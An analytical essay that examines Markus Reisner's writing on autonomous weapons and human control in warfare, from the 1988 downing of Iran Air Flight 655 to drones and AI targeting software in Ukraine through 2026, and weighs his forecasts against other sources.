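# Markus Reisner on AI, autonomy and human control in future warfare

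## Who Reisner is and what he means by autonomy and human control

Markus Reisner (born 1978) is an Austrian army officer, historian and legal scholar who studies unmanned and autonomous weapons. He is a colonel of the General Staff and heads officer training at the Theresian Military Academy in Wiener Neustadt. He is best known for his video analyses and interviews on the war in Ukraine, but his interest in autonomous weapons predates the Russian invasion of 2022. In his doctoral thesis at the University of Vienna, *Robotic Wars* (2017), he examined what happens to the rules of war as machines do more of the finding and attacking of targets.

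The dispute in this field is mostly about control. Armed forces have long used machines that steer, track and aim. It is much less clear how far a machine may go in choosing whom or what to attack, and whether a person who formally approves the attack still decides anything.

### From reconnaissance officer to legal scholar

According to the CV in his thesis, Reisner spent five years at a technical secondary school for mechanical engineering and automation, then four at the military academy, and became a lieutenant in 2002. After two years in a reconnaissance battalion, he moved to the Jagdkommando, Austria's special forces, where he stayed until 2013. Between 2004 and 2010 he deployed to Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan, Chad and the Central African Republic. *Colonel Dr. Markus Reisner, PhD*, a short profile from the Clausewitz Network for Strategic Studies (CNSS), also lists deployments to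 Iraq and Mali.

He earned his first doctorate, in history, in 2014, on the air war over Austria in the Second World War. He completed a PhD in interdisciplinary legal studies in 2017, and attended the General Staff course during most of his work on it. From 2020 he ran research at the academy. He commanded the Guards, the army's honour guard battalion in Vienna, from 2022 to 2024, before taking up his present post.

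In the introduction to the thesis, Reisner traces his interest in the subject to his military service. As a commander in Bosnia, he requested a tactical drone for the first time, to reconnoitre a specific target. In Afghanistan he saw how an army fights with partly autonomous weapons, and he writes that the events left a lasting impression. On a sabbatical in 2009 and 2010, he advised EMT, a German manufacturer of small military drones. He recalls long and intense conversations with its designers about the "Janus-faced character" of what they were building.

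Reisner came to the subject as a user of these systems and, briefly, as an adviser to the industry. He thought the change would be as large as those brought by gunpowder, the aeroplane, the tank or the atomic bomb. He took as his motto a passage by the Austrian philosopher Günther Anders, who said he wrote his predictions down so that they would not come true, because nothing is more dreadful than being right. If Reisner meant the motto seriously, his forecasts are partly warnings, which makes it hard to judge them by whether they came true.

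### Automation and autonomy

Reisner describes an automatic machine as one that regulates a process as people specified beforehand, such as a production line in a car factory or the autopilot of an airliner. The machine adjusts in response to sensor data, and a person watching the displays can step in at any moment. An autonomous machine receives a goal and works out for itself how to reach it.

Reisner takes his definition of an autonomous system from the British Ministry of Defence. According to this definition, the system can understand "higher level intent", perceive its surroundings and choose among several courses of action. It does not depend on human oversight, although a person may still oversee it. Its overall activity will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be. This matters for weapons because a commander could know that a drone will search a particular valley for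 tanks and still not know which vehicle it will attack, or when.

Reisner measures degrees of autonomy in this sense using the OODA loop, a military decision cycle whose steps are observe, orient, decide and act. For a machine, these steps are gathering information, analysing it, reaching a decision and carrying it out. A drone that finds and recognises a tank but leaves the decision to its operator performs the first two steps. At the highest degree of autonomy, the machine performs all four, and the military receives the result, a target that the system has found, classified, attacked and destroyed.

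The definitions do not settle which weapons count as autonomous. The British one is strict, because it requires a machine to understand what its commander wants. Reisner also quotes a broader definition that the International Committee of the Red Cross used for an expert meeting in 2014, which covers any weapon that can independently select and attack targets. He classes Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships use against incoming missiles at close range, as automatic. Under the Red Cross definition, it would arguably count as autonomous whenever its crew leaves it in automatic mode. So the choice of definition determines whether autonomous weapons are still to come or have been at sea for decades, and Reisner notes that states had not agreed on one.

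### In, on and out of the loop

Separately, Reisner sorts armed robots by what the human operator can still do, a distinction he takes from a 2013 study for the European Parliament. A hypothetical attack illustrates the three arrangements. Suppose a drone is patrolling a road behind the front, and its software classifies a truck as an enemy ammunition carrier.

With a human in the loop, the drone may follow the truck, plan its approach and aim, but it cannot attack until a person approves. If the operator hesitates or the radio link fails, the truck keeps driving.

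With a human on the loop, the same drone begins the attack by itself while the operator watches and can call it off. If the operator is unsure and does nothing, the attack now goes ahead.

When the human is out of the loop, the drone selects and attacks the truck, and nobody can intervene in time. The operator may have launched the drone an hour earlier with no particular truck in mind.

The study further divides this last group by the setting in which the weapons can operate. A weapon that attacks without human control in a narrow, predefined setting is "automated", while one that can do so in an open and unpredictable environment is "fully autonomous". A gun that fires at anything approaching a ship at missile speed is automated, and a drone that chooses among vehicles on a public road is fully autonomous.

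The lines between these categories are probably less clear in use than in their definitions. A supervised weapon must be overseen in real time, but the definition sets no minimum for how much time the supervisor gets. Someone who has two seconds to notice that the supposed ammunition carrier is a bread van is on the loop in name only. Approval can also mean little when the person giving it can't check what the machine or the crew around it reports. Reisner opens with the case of a captain in roughly that position.

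### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. Reisner tells the story in the first pages of his thesis to show how dependent on technology people had already become.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a defence system that links radar, weapons control and databases by computer. Reisner writes that Aegis can detect an approaching object, classify it by comparing its signature with a database, and start countermeasures automatically. Because a ship has so little time to respond to a missile or a jet, the human operator is pushed into a monitoring role. That morning, by his account, Aegis reported an Iranian F-14 fighter moving in to attack. The captain decided to fire two missiles, and both hit the airliner. According to Reisner, the official American investigation found that Aegis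 had put the aircraft in the wrong category, but his footnote cites a 2013 Washington Post article, not the investigation.

The investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found something quite different. His findings and his superiors' comments make up the US Department of Defense's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, so it could compare, minute by minute, what the system recorded with what the crew believed.

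At 10:13 local time the Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. The ship's radar picked it up at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as procedure required. The plane's transponder sent a civilian code throughout the flight.

At about 10:20 the crew member responsible for identification reported a different code, one that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. The tapes contain no such signal from the airliner. According to Fogarty, the man had selected the aircraft on his console, but his transponder query stayed fixed on the area around the airport for almost ninety seconds. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day, so the reply could well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. "F-14" was repeated around the control room,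 and someone labelled the track with it on the large display.

The crew radioed repeated warnings and got no answer. One officer stood up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show he had heard. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the cruiser was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. At around 15 miles, another crew member began calling out that the aircraft was descending, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the report on without looking at the readout in front of him, and later testified: "I had no reason to doubt them." At 10:24 Rogers turned the firing key. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet while it was still climbing inside its assigned air corridor.

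Fogarty concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed". Navy medical specialists suggested that "scenario fulfillment" explained the false reports, meaning that once the men were convinced they faced a fighter, they unconsciously misread the data to fit. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", which was a matter for human judgment. The press concluded that the men were to blame rather than the machine, as in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

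Some distrust of the investigation is reasonable, because the American military was investigating itself and Crowe even put the principal responsibility on Iran. But the finding that matters here rests on recorded data, and the crew of a second American ship, USS Sides, also saw a civilian code and a rising aircraft. Reisner is wrong on this narrow point, because the crew of the Vincennes misclassified the aircraft.

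In the terms set out above, Rogers was in the loop, because the missiles could not launch until he turned his key. The ship's two Phalanx guns, the weapons best able to act by themselves, played no part, because one was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" order on it. The US Department of Defense report contains an argument for trusting the machine more, since Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

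Relying too heavily on that sentence would be a mistake. Crowe pointed out that without the F-14 label the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". It had left an airfield that fighters used, was heading for the ship and did not answer. Crowe thought Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If so, a computer applying the same rules would have had much the same grounds to shoot, even if all its data had been correct.

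Part of Reisner's point still holds after the correction, because Rogers had full authority over the weapon but almost no way to check the information he acted on. He knew of the possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided, and most of his attention was on the gunboats. The large display could not show altitude, so he relied on what others told him. The transponder query did not automatically follow a selected aircraft, which made the first error easy to make.

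The evidence on speed is mixed. Fogarty observed that naval weapons can reach beyond the range at which sensors can evaluate a contact, and often react faster than sensors can evaluate it, which is close to Reisner's own view. Crowe blamed geography, arguing that a long-range radar normally gives a crew more time but that the Vincennes lost this advantage by operating so near an airfield. "Monitoring" also doesn't describe the work of the men in the control room very well. They were labelling, querying, warning and shouting, but the checking failed.

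The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to their displays. Washington's remedies kept the human in place, and they make sense as long as a person makes the decision.

### The question of the thesis

By 2017 Reisner no longer considered that condition secure. He wrote that human operators still controlled the use of armed drones, but that engineers were already working on ways to do without the operators. The technology was also spreading. By the end of 2013, 82 states owned unmanned reconnaissance or weapon systems of some kind, and in the winter of 2016/17 Islamic State was using converted commercial quadcopters against Iraqi troops advancing on Mosul.

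Reisner asked about the law early because the rules had followed the damage in both world wars. People realized how terrible new weapons could be only after poison gas was used in the First World War, and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 came after the bombing of cities in the Second.

The main question of Reisner's thesis is whether the use of increasingly autonomous unmanned weapons is compatible with existing international law and present-day ethics, or whether states need to extend the law and define exact ethical limits. Three parts, titled "Drone Killing", "Legal Killing" and "Just Killing", cover first the machines and the wars in which armies use them, then international law, then ethics. Reisner also wanted practical answers for the Austrian army: which systems it should buy, whether these should only protect soldiers or also carry weapons, and how to train troops who will meet such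 machines abroad.

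## What the war in Ukraine changed in his view, 2022 to 2025

On 4 March 2022, eight days into the Russian invasion, an interviewer for the online military magazine SPARTANAT asked Reisner whether people were overrating drones because the technology was fairly new (*Ukraine*, 2022). He made only modest claims for them. Russian forces, he said, used drones for close reconnaissance, directing artillery and electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving radio signals), and perhaps had a few armed ones. Ukraine had used the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone that carries guided missiles, to hit an air defence system, a railway tank wagon and some convoys in the first days, but he could not say whether any TB2s were still in use. He did not mention autonomy or AI in the interview. On 2 May, a second SPARTANAT item, also titled *Ukraine* (2022), introduced a video in which he explained the drones used in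 the war, from the TB2 down to a hobby quadcopter that soldiers used as a scout.

Reisner had been much less cautious eight months earlier. In *Teilautonomisierte Kampfverbände* ("partly autonomous combat units"), a July 2021 research report for the Austrian army, he wrote that future war would be fought mainly with drones (Reisner, 2021). His main evidence was the 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020. Azerbaijan used old, remotely controlled transport planes as bait to locate Armenian air defences, and destroyed those defences early in the war. It then attacked with TB2s and with loitering drones, which circle over an area until they find or receive a target and dive into it. By Reisner's account, Azerbaijan destroyed almost the entire Armenian force within five weeks.

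In his 2017 thesis, Reisner foresaw swarms and greater autonomy, but wrote that conventional wars between states seemed to be becoming the exception. He had dropped that assumption before Russia invaded. In the 2021 report, he considered a confrontation between great powers conceivable again, and read Ukraine's purchase of TB2s and its work on loitering drones as signs of the next escalation. After 2022 his view changed more narrowly, on what happens when both sides have drones.

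### The glass battlefield

Reisner saw a clear asymmetry in Karabakh, where drones let Azerbaijan find and strike its enemy almost without resistance and so keep advancing. By late 2023, both armies in Ukraine had huge numbers of drones. In an interview with the German broadcaster ntv, available in translation as Aussiedlerbote's *Ukrainians are "beset by swarms of drones"*, Reisner said that each side could now see what the other was doing. Ukrainian troops came under drone attack the moment they started moving.

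Reisner used the term "glass battlefield" for this in *Drones are revolutionizing warfare*, an interview with Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform. He said Valerii Zaluzhnyi had described quite accurately what theorists already called the *gläsernes Gefechtsfeld*. The interview is undated but almost certainly from 2024, since it refers to Zaluzhnyi as the former commander-in-chief, a post he lost in February 2024, and mentions a plan to buy up to a million FPV drones that year.

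Reisner concluded that it was no longer possible to manoeuvre or take preparatory measures. His argument is roughly that an attacking army has to gather vehicles, ammunition and soldiers near the front, clear a route through obstacles, and break through before the defender can bring up reserves. Much of this takes hours or days and is visible from above. With tens of thousands of drones in use, the defender sees the preparations and can hit them before the attack begins. If the defender tries to exploit a failed attack, his own troops are just as visible.

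He compared this to the First World War, when barbed wire and machine guns produced a stalemate that he said ended with the arrival of tanks. Zaluzhnyi had called for an invention comparable to Chinese black powder, and Reisner used the same image for a modern counterpart to the tank. He explained that the invention would have to give an army mastery of the electromagnetic field, which meant a breakthrough in radio communication with drones.

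The premise about surveillance is well supported. Rapp (2025), in *Der Elektromagnetische Kampf im Krieg in der Ukraine*, also finds that unobserved movement near the front has become almost impossible. But the paper gives several connected reasons why firepower dominates movement in Ukraine, including deep belts of defences and ground that turns to mud and limits where vehicles can go. If those matter much, solving the drone problem wouldn't by itself restore manoeuvre. The tank is also a weaker precedent than Reisner suggests. The first tanks, in 1916, did not break the German front, and the Allied advances of 1918 owed a great deal to better artillery and infantry tactics.

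Reisner had also described an exception himself. In the 2023 interview he said Ukrainian troops near Kherson had concentrated their jammers on one part of the front and stopped Russian drones from working there. This let them get about a battalion, several hundred soldiers, across the Dnipro. The Russians responded with glide bombs, which their aircraft released from a safe distance. An army could stop the other side's drones from working in one place for a while, if it was willing to leave other sectors with fewer jammers. "No longer possible" is probably too strong for what he had observed, though large manoeuvres were clearly very difficult.

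### Jamming and the pilot

An FPV drone is a small attack drone that a pilot flies by live video. It normally needs one radio signal to carry commands to the drone and another to carry the video back. A jammer drowns out one or both signals with noise on the same frequencies. Jamming is more effective near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from its pilot, so the link is likely to fail just when the pilot most needs to steer.

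Jamming had troubled Ukraine well before Reisner's interview with Ukrinform. Krolik (2023) reports in *The invisible war in Ukraine being fought over radio waves* that reconnaissance drones from the German firm Quantum Systems had worked smoothly for months before they began falling from the sky in late 2022. The company's engineers traced the crashes to Russian jamming. A year later Reisner said that Russia could jam around three quarters of Ukrainian drones. He gave no source for the figure, so it is best read as a rough estimate.

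One way to make a drone less vulnerable is to make it less dependent on its pilot. Software can track a target in the camera image and steer the drone over the last stretch after the link is lost. A human is still in the loop, because the pilot chose the target and approved the attack before losing contact. But this software doesn't help if the link fails before the pilot has found a target. To attack anyway, the drone must choose the target itself, which takes the human out of the loop. An army trying to waste fewer drones could therefore end up with autonomous weapons without ever deciding that it wanted them.

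This is an inference from the situation Reisner describes, and he does not draw it in his interview with Ukrinform. He asks instead for a better radio link, which is almost the opposite remedy because it would keep the pilot in control.

Jamming doesn't force armies to adopt autonomy either. *Ukraine's low-tech defense against Russian drones* (Connolly, 2025) reported that by July 2025 many of the Russian drones attacking the front-line town of Orikhiv were immune to jamming because they used fibre-optic cables. A cable carries the pilot's commands and the video without a radio link, so a person can steer until impact. But it restricts range and can snag or break, so there is still a reason to want onboard autonomy. According to *A shield against FPV drones* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025), Russia was still going to have plenty of conventional radio-controlled FPVs, and was deploying more FPVs partly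 because it was training more operators, which suggests that the drones still needed them.

### The "real revolution" and the "drone army"

In the 2024 interview Reisner also took a side in the debate over whether warfare was going through an evolution or a revolution. He was "convinced that we are going through a real revolution" because drones now had a significant effect on how armies fight. In 2021 he had reported only that people were already speaking of a new revolution.

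By his reasoning, most successful weapons would count as revolutionary, since most affect how armies fight. Drones also had different effects in the two wars he relied on. In Karabakh they helped one side win within weeks, while in Ukraine, by his own account, they helped prevent either side from winning. Both effects might deserve the word "revolution", but an army would buy different things depending on which kind of war it expected to fight.

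He complained that Western armed forces were watching all this with bewilderment and had not drawn conclusions that led to structural changes or suitable purchases. He had complained similarly in 2021 that almost no European army could detect and fight off loitering drones. In *Drohnenkriegsführung im Ukrainekrieg*, an analysis from ETH Zurich, Capaul suggests that Western forces could keep pace by building some capacity early and improving it step by step, instead of trying to skip ahead. This seems sensible where each side keeps countering the other's latest drone. It also suggests that waiting for a single invention on the scale of black powder would be a mistake.

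Reisner sounded more optimistic in Ukrinform's *Ukraine's 'drone army' a nightmare for Russian invaders*, which dates from about August 2025, as it refers to a budget law signed on 31 July. He called the "drone army" the key to Ukraine's success. He said Russian troops faced hundreds of thousands of drones, which soldiers operated from a safe distance. Ukraine used FPV drones at the front, medium-range drones behind it, and long-range drones against targets deep inside Russia.

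Reisner changed his assessment of how Ukraine made FPV drones. In 2023 he described its small backyard workshops as a weakness, because Russia was producing FPVs industrially and flooding the battlefield with them. By 2025 he saw decentralised production as a strength, since Russia would find it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to disrupt a nationwide network. Both judgments can be right if steady funding had allowed the network to grow, as he said it had. However, he was speaking to the news agency of a country at war, and the article gives no production figures against which to check his claim.

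His claims about autonomy are harder to accept as they stand. "We already see drones operating in swarms, sharing data among themselves," he told Ukrinform, adding that full autonomous interaction was only a matter of time. He gave no example. Individual pilots flew most of the drones in these years, and drones flown that way are not a swarm in the sense of machines that coordinate with one another. In an interview with Rozouvan in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, probably from July 2024, Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's chief of electronic and cyber warfare, said that Russia could launch multiple drones but had not yet achieved swarming. Pavlenko was speaking only about Russia, and a year before Reisner's remark, so this doesn't show that Reisner was wrong about every unit on either side.

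Reisner uses the word "swarm" loosely. In the 2023 interview, the "swarms" facing Ukrainian troops were just large numbers of drones. In his 2021 report, he described swarming as the simultaneous use of many nearly identical systems, then quoted an American study about machines that coordinate themselves. Much of what happened in Ukraine fits the first description, but the second is the one that matters for human control.

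In 2021 Reisner warned that an armoured unit without its own protection would inevitably fall victim to swarms of highly autonomous "flying anti-tank mines". FPV drones in Ukraine had nearly that effect on vehicles, but most of them had a pilot. The war therefore confirmed the danger to armour but had not yet shown that autonomy was necessary to produce it.

### The foreword of October 2025

Reisner returned to autonomy in a foreword to the Theresan Military Academy's *Wartech Nexus*, a conference volume dated 30 October 2025. He expects that, in the longer term, fully autonomous reconnaissance and weapon systems with "low levels" of AI will resolve moderately complex situations on their own. He also wants military and political leaders to explain the advantages and disadvantages of such systems clearly to the public.

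Much of the foreword repeats passages from the introduction to Reisner's 2017 thesis nearly unchanged, and it mentions neither Ukraine nor jamming. He writes of weapons that can kill anywhere in the world without endangering the army's own soldiers. This fits American drones over Afghanistan better than it fits FPV pilots working within reach of Russian artillery and drones. The foreword suggests that the war had changed his account of the battlefield more than his basic picture of where the technology was heading, though a short foreword is not the place for a full revision of his views, and he may simply have reused a text that he still agreed with.

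Alexander Schäbler, a captain in the German armed forces, is much more sceptical in *1+1 ≠ 2*, an article in the same Theresian Military Academy volume. He argues against technological determinism, here the belief that superior technology guarantees success in battle. His central concept is "digital friction", the obstacles, delays and inefficiencies that digital systems themselves bring into war. Forces that depend on networks, electricity and satellite signals can fail badly when an enemy cuts these off. He points to Ukraine, where Russian strikes on the power grid disrupted military communications and troops got by with mobile generators, ordinary chat groups and phone networks.

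Schäbler takes drones seriously, citing a Ukrainian official's estimate that they cause 70 percent of casualties on both sides. He shares Reisner's impatience with Western armies. He notes that NATO plans its capabilities in four-year cycles, so new equipment may be obsolete when it arrives. But he fears that these armies will modernise by giving up skills they would need if the technology stopped working. He wants unannounced large-scale exercises that are allowed to fail, and officers who can still lead without a network.

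Reisner argues that drones have brought back the stalemate of the First World War. Schäbler makes a similar comparison, but warns that the front could quickly come to resemble early 20th-century warfare if jamming or power failures shut down digital warfare on a large scale. The two claims are compatible if Rapp is right that the stalemate has several causes. But they give an army different reasons to worry, and Schäbler's scenario remains largely untested.

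His objection applies only partly to the autonomous weapons in Reisner's forecast. A drone that can finish its mission without a radio link is less vulnerable to jamming than one that needs a pilot, so in this respect autonomy reduces digital friction. But autonomy also means relying on software in situations its designers may not have foreseen. Schäbler gives the example of Tesla's self-driving cars, which had accidents because of small variations in roads or signposts. Reisner does not say what he counts as a moderately complex situation, or whether a village street with both soldiers and civilians would qualify.

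## His 2026 account of AI in targeting and his forecasts for later wars

The foreword of October 2025 placed fully autonomous weapons in "the longer term", but by the following summer Reisner gave AI a much more immediate role. In *Mit KI erleben wir einen Evolutionsschritt im Krieg*, for ntv on 8 June 2026, Niemeyer (2026) asked how Ukraine was keeping the Russians in check at the front while also hitting distant oil-export infrastructure. Reisner credited AI and explained why a new phase of the war was beginning. The headline quotes him as saying that with AI "we are experiencing an evolutionary step in war".

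The new wording is milder than Reisner's in 2024, when he called the effect of drones a "real revolution", though he was now talking about AI and not about drones in general. In The Insider's *General AI* (2026), Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, calls the war one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history. Schmidt has a commercial interest in the subject, since he founded Perennial Autonomy, which makes AI-enabled drones for Ukraine.

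The two successes in the ntv interview call for different uses of AI. An oil terminal does not move, so a planner can choose it weeks ahead and load its position into the drone before launch. AI can then help plan a route around air defences, or keep the drone on course without satellite navigation by comparing the ground below with stored images. Cruise missiles have done something similar for decades, so the main novelty is that cheap drones can do it too. A truck at the front may be gone in five minutes, so someone has to find it, identify it and get a weapon there in time. Using AI for these tasks brings it much closer to the decision to kill than using it for route planning or navigation.

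AI alone can hardly explain either success. Ukraine was already holding most of its front with piloted drones before 2026, and the mud and deep defences that Rapp described slowed Russian attacks whatever software the defenders used. The phrase "evolutionary step" fits fairly well if it means that AI made an existing way of fighting faster and cheaper.

### Software that proposes targets

ntv tagged the interview with the name of Palantir, an American company whose software combines military data from many sources. According to The Insider, Palantir and the Ukrainian armed forces both benefit from their partnership, and Ukraine also has a battlefield management system of its own, Delta.

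Software of this kind broadly works by combining clues that are each weak alone. Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a line of trees, a receiver picks up a radio signal nearby, and a satellite image from that morning shows fresh vehicle tracks. The software puts all three on one map, matched by time and place. An image-recognition program marks a shape in the video as a probable artillery piece. The system then ranks this object against others and suggests which drone or gun could reach it soonest.

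The officer who receives the suggestion is still a human in the loop, who decides whether the shape is a gun, whether civilians are too close, and whether to attack. But the officer chooses from a list that the machine has drawn up. If the software fails to recognise a second gun, nobody decides whether to attack it. The same can happen if the software ranks the gun low and the gun moves before anyone reads that far down the list. The officer may also be no more able to check what the screen shows than the captain of the Vincennes was.

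Four days after Reisner's interview, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reported a similar view from inside the Ukrainian defence ministry. The AI chief expected the advantage to go to the side whose system has more data, understands it better and "proposes solutions". A system that proposes solutions leaves the decision to a person, but it also puts pressure on that person, because a side that collects more proposals than it can check wastes part of its advantage.

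How serious this pressure is depends on whether the army is short of staff or short of time for each decision. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and each takes two minutes to check, the checking takes about 33 hours, which is too much for one officer but manageable for five. More staff will not help with a rocket launcher that stops for ninety seconds, fires and drives off, because a two-minute check takes too long. Only the second case gives a strong reason to remove the person, and it applies only to some targets. People who argue that humans are too slow for modern war tend to treat the two cases as one.

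Western forces are also adopting such software. In July 2026, 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026), citing The Times, reported that NATO had integrated Palantir's Maven Smart System to track Russian troops, analyse intelligence and plan operations. Reisner had complained in 2024 that Western armed forces were not drawing conclusions from Ukraine that led to suitable purchases, but this criticism was no longer quite fair for targeting software.

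### Guidance after the link is lost

AI can also run on the attacking drone itself. WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, reported from a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance software. An employee asked for an attempt "from 200 meters with a big dive". The operator locked onto an old Lada, and the drone then flew itself, correcting its path and diving at the car. Just before impact, the operator took back control and called off the attack so that the team could use the Lada again.

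In the test, a person chose a car as the target, approved the attack and could still cancel it. Cancelling required a working radio link, so the operator could not have stopped the attack under jamming. The main purpose of the software is to finish attacks when the link has failed.

How much control the operator loses depends mostly on how far from the target the drone locks on. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers 200 metres in about seven seconds. Without the software, a jammed pilot would have lost control for those seconds anyway, and would have lost the drone too. If the operator could lock on from two kilometres away, the drone would fly on its own for more than a minute. In that time, a bus could pull up beside the target, or the software could switch to a similar vehicle. Lock-on range is therefore a better guide to human control than whether the maker calls the drone autonomous.

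AI guidance appeals to militaries because it could raise the hit rate. In 2024 Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Ukraine's defence-technology agency Brave1, told Reuters that most FPV units were hitting their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and predicted around 80 percent for AI-guided drones. At 80 percent an army would need an average of 1.25 drones per hit, compared with 2.5 at 40 percent. But the 80 percent figure is a forecast rather than a result measured at the front, and it comes from an official whose agency exists to promote such technology.

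Any such hit rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. A rate measured from launch includes drones that jamming brought down before their pilots found a target, while a rate measured from lock-on leaves them out. Both count hits on the wrong vehicle, so they can show that onboard guidance saves drones but not that it picks out lawful targets.

### Autonomous attack and swarms by late 2026

By late 2026 onboard guidance was in use at the front. In November, *KI am Schlachtfeld* (Fuchs, 2026) reported that both sides were using masses of drones that increasingly flew with the help of AI. *Война становится похожей на "Терминатора"* (24 Канал, 2026) reported on 1 December that drones could already work after losing contact with their operators, but described a contest between autonomous machines as still to come.

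Some Russian drones may have gone further. *Такие технологии Россия применяет давно* (Скубей, 2026) cites Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, as saying that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in using neural networks on drones. He named two autonomous types, the V2U and a new version of the Molniya. He said Russian systems could recognise a soldier by the presence of a weapon, and that Ukraine was not yet using this technology on a large scale.

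The article appeared on RT, a Russian state outlet with an obvious interest in the story. The claim is more believable than most of what RT publishes about Russian weapons, because it comes from a Ukrainian official and doesn't make Ukraine look good. But Beskrestnov may have wanted to alarm his own side into spending more. His statement is decent evidence that such drones exist, but it doesn't reliably show how well they work.

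If the description is right, it raises a legal problem that the Lada test does not, because international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, doesn't treat everyone with a weapon as a target. Army medics may carry light arms to defend themselves and their patients. A surrendering soldier may still have a rifle on his back, and a badly wounded one may be lying on top of his. A farmer may own a shotgun. A pilot watching the video could miss any of these circumstances too, but can at least look for them, while a program that searches for the outline of a weapon does not.

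Reisner's timing now seems too cautious in one respect, because less than a year after he placed fully autonomous systems in the longer term, a Ukrainian official described drones that came close. However, he was forecasting systems that could resolve situations "of moderate complexity", and recognising a rifle is much simpler than judging what the person holding it is doing. The drones Beskrestnov described might fit the "low levels" of AI in Reisner's forecast but not the rest of it.

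They also give little support to his August 2025 statement that drones were already operating in swarms, because a drone can find and attack a soldier without communicating with other drones.

By October 2026, senior Ukrainians expected faster change than Reisner had forecast in the foreword. That month, РБК-Україна's *Рік до війни без людей?* ("A Year Until War Without People?", 2026) presented experts' responses to Zelensky's warning that AI could within months take on battlefield decisions and greatly reduce the human role. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's unmanned forces, was blunter. In 24 Канал's *Человечество теряет контроль* (2026), he warned that humanity was losing control over the development of military AI and that autonomous drones were becoming hard to govern. His warning deserves some weight because he commands the forces that would gain most from such weapons, but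 it is still a warning about where things are going. Zelensky's forecast will be easy to check because it covers only months.

### Whether law and design can keep a person in control

The legal case for human control starts from proportionality, the rule that an attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of the particular attack. The balance can change from one attack to the next, for instance when civilians walk up to a vehicle. If only a person can do this weighing, then nobody has done it when a drone picks its own targets among civilians, and states can object under existing law without a new treaty.

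Engineers can build limits into the weapon as well. A drone could attack only within a small area and for a short time, after a commander has checked that no civilians are there. It could ignore people and look only for tanks. It could also break off whenever it loses its link, which would preserve human control best but make the drone useless when jammed. A fibre-optic cable avoids this trade-off but limits the drone's range. The limits on area and time seem the most promising because they keep much of the military benefit, but they depend on the commander's information still being right when the drone arrives.

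Such limits may be hard to enforce once they exist mainly in software. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian firms are developing standalone AI software that can run on various platforms. The same FPV airframe can serve as an attack drone, a bomber, a scout or a radio relay, depending on what soldiers attach to it. An inspector could not tell from a count of such drones what any of them will do when its link fails.

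Governments may not want strict limits either. In *Autonome Waffen*, published by the German investigative outlet Correctiv in September, Eckert (2026) reported that the German government considers the use of weapons without human involvement possible in principle. Germany is also pressing internationally for more room for autonomous weapons. "In principle" could cover anything from a ship's gun like Phalanx to a drone that picks out vehicles on a road, and a rule could permit the first without permitting the second. But Germany's position is a reason to doubt any simple assurance that democracies will insist on a person approving each attack. It also suggests that if people are removed from these decisions, governments as well as engineers will have contributed to it.

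Even approving every attack might not keep a war under control. РБК's *Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Economist, describes robotic systems that act faster than people can assess the consequences. If two armies both use them, a clash could escalate without anyone intending it. Limits on where and when a system operates would help only if they also restrict how it may respond to an attack.

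In his foreword of 2025, Reisner asks military and political leaders to explain such systems openly to the public. This is a modest remedy, since an informed public could still approve of weapons that nobody supervises. But it does address Leon Oelschläger's complaint in Blätter's *Automatisierter Krieg* (2026) that armed forces are handing decisions about targets to technology with hardly any discussion of the ethical and legal questions.

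Arms companies are unlikely to lead that discussion. In *KI im Krieg*, Jungbauer (2026) asked Benedikt Bussmann, an ethics researcher who joined the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall in October 2026, whether he was the company's fig leaf. Bussmann agreed that ethical fig leaves exist, citing FIFA's ethics commission, and said Rheinmetall was not there to do ethics.

### European forces and the next confrontation

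In September 2026, in Heute's *Die aktuellen Angriffe sind nur ein Vorgeschmack* (2026), Reisner called the information space the central battlefield between Russia and NATO. He described the current attacks as only a foretaste and expected the next confrontation to differ from the present front, with hybrid attacks, sabotage and drones rather than a massive invasion. Much of this forecast is easy to fulfil because, by his account, such attacks were already under way, but his expectation that no massive invasion will come is riskier.

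If he is right, Europe would mostly face drones in peacetime. A drone over an airport flies among airliners, and police rules on the use of force would normally apply instead of the law of armed conflict. Software that detects and tracks such drones is well justified, but the case for a weapon that fires at them without human approval is much weaker. The USS Vincennes was in a similar position near Bandar Abbas in 1988, when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down.

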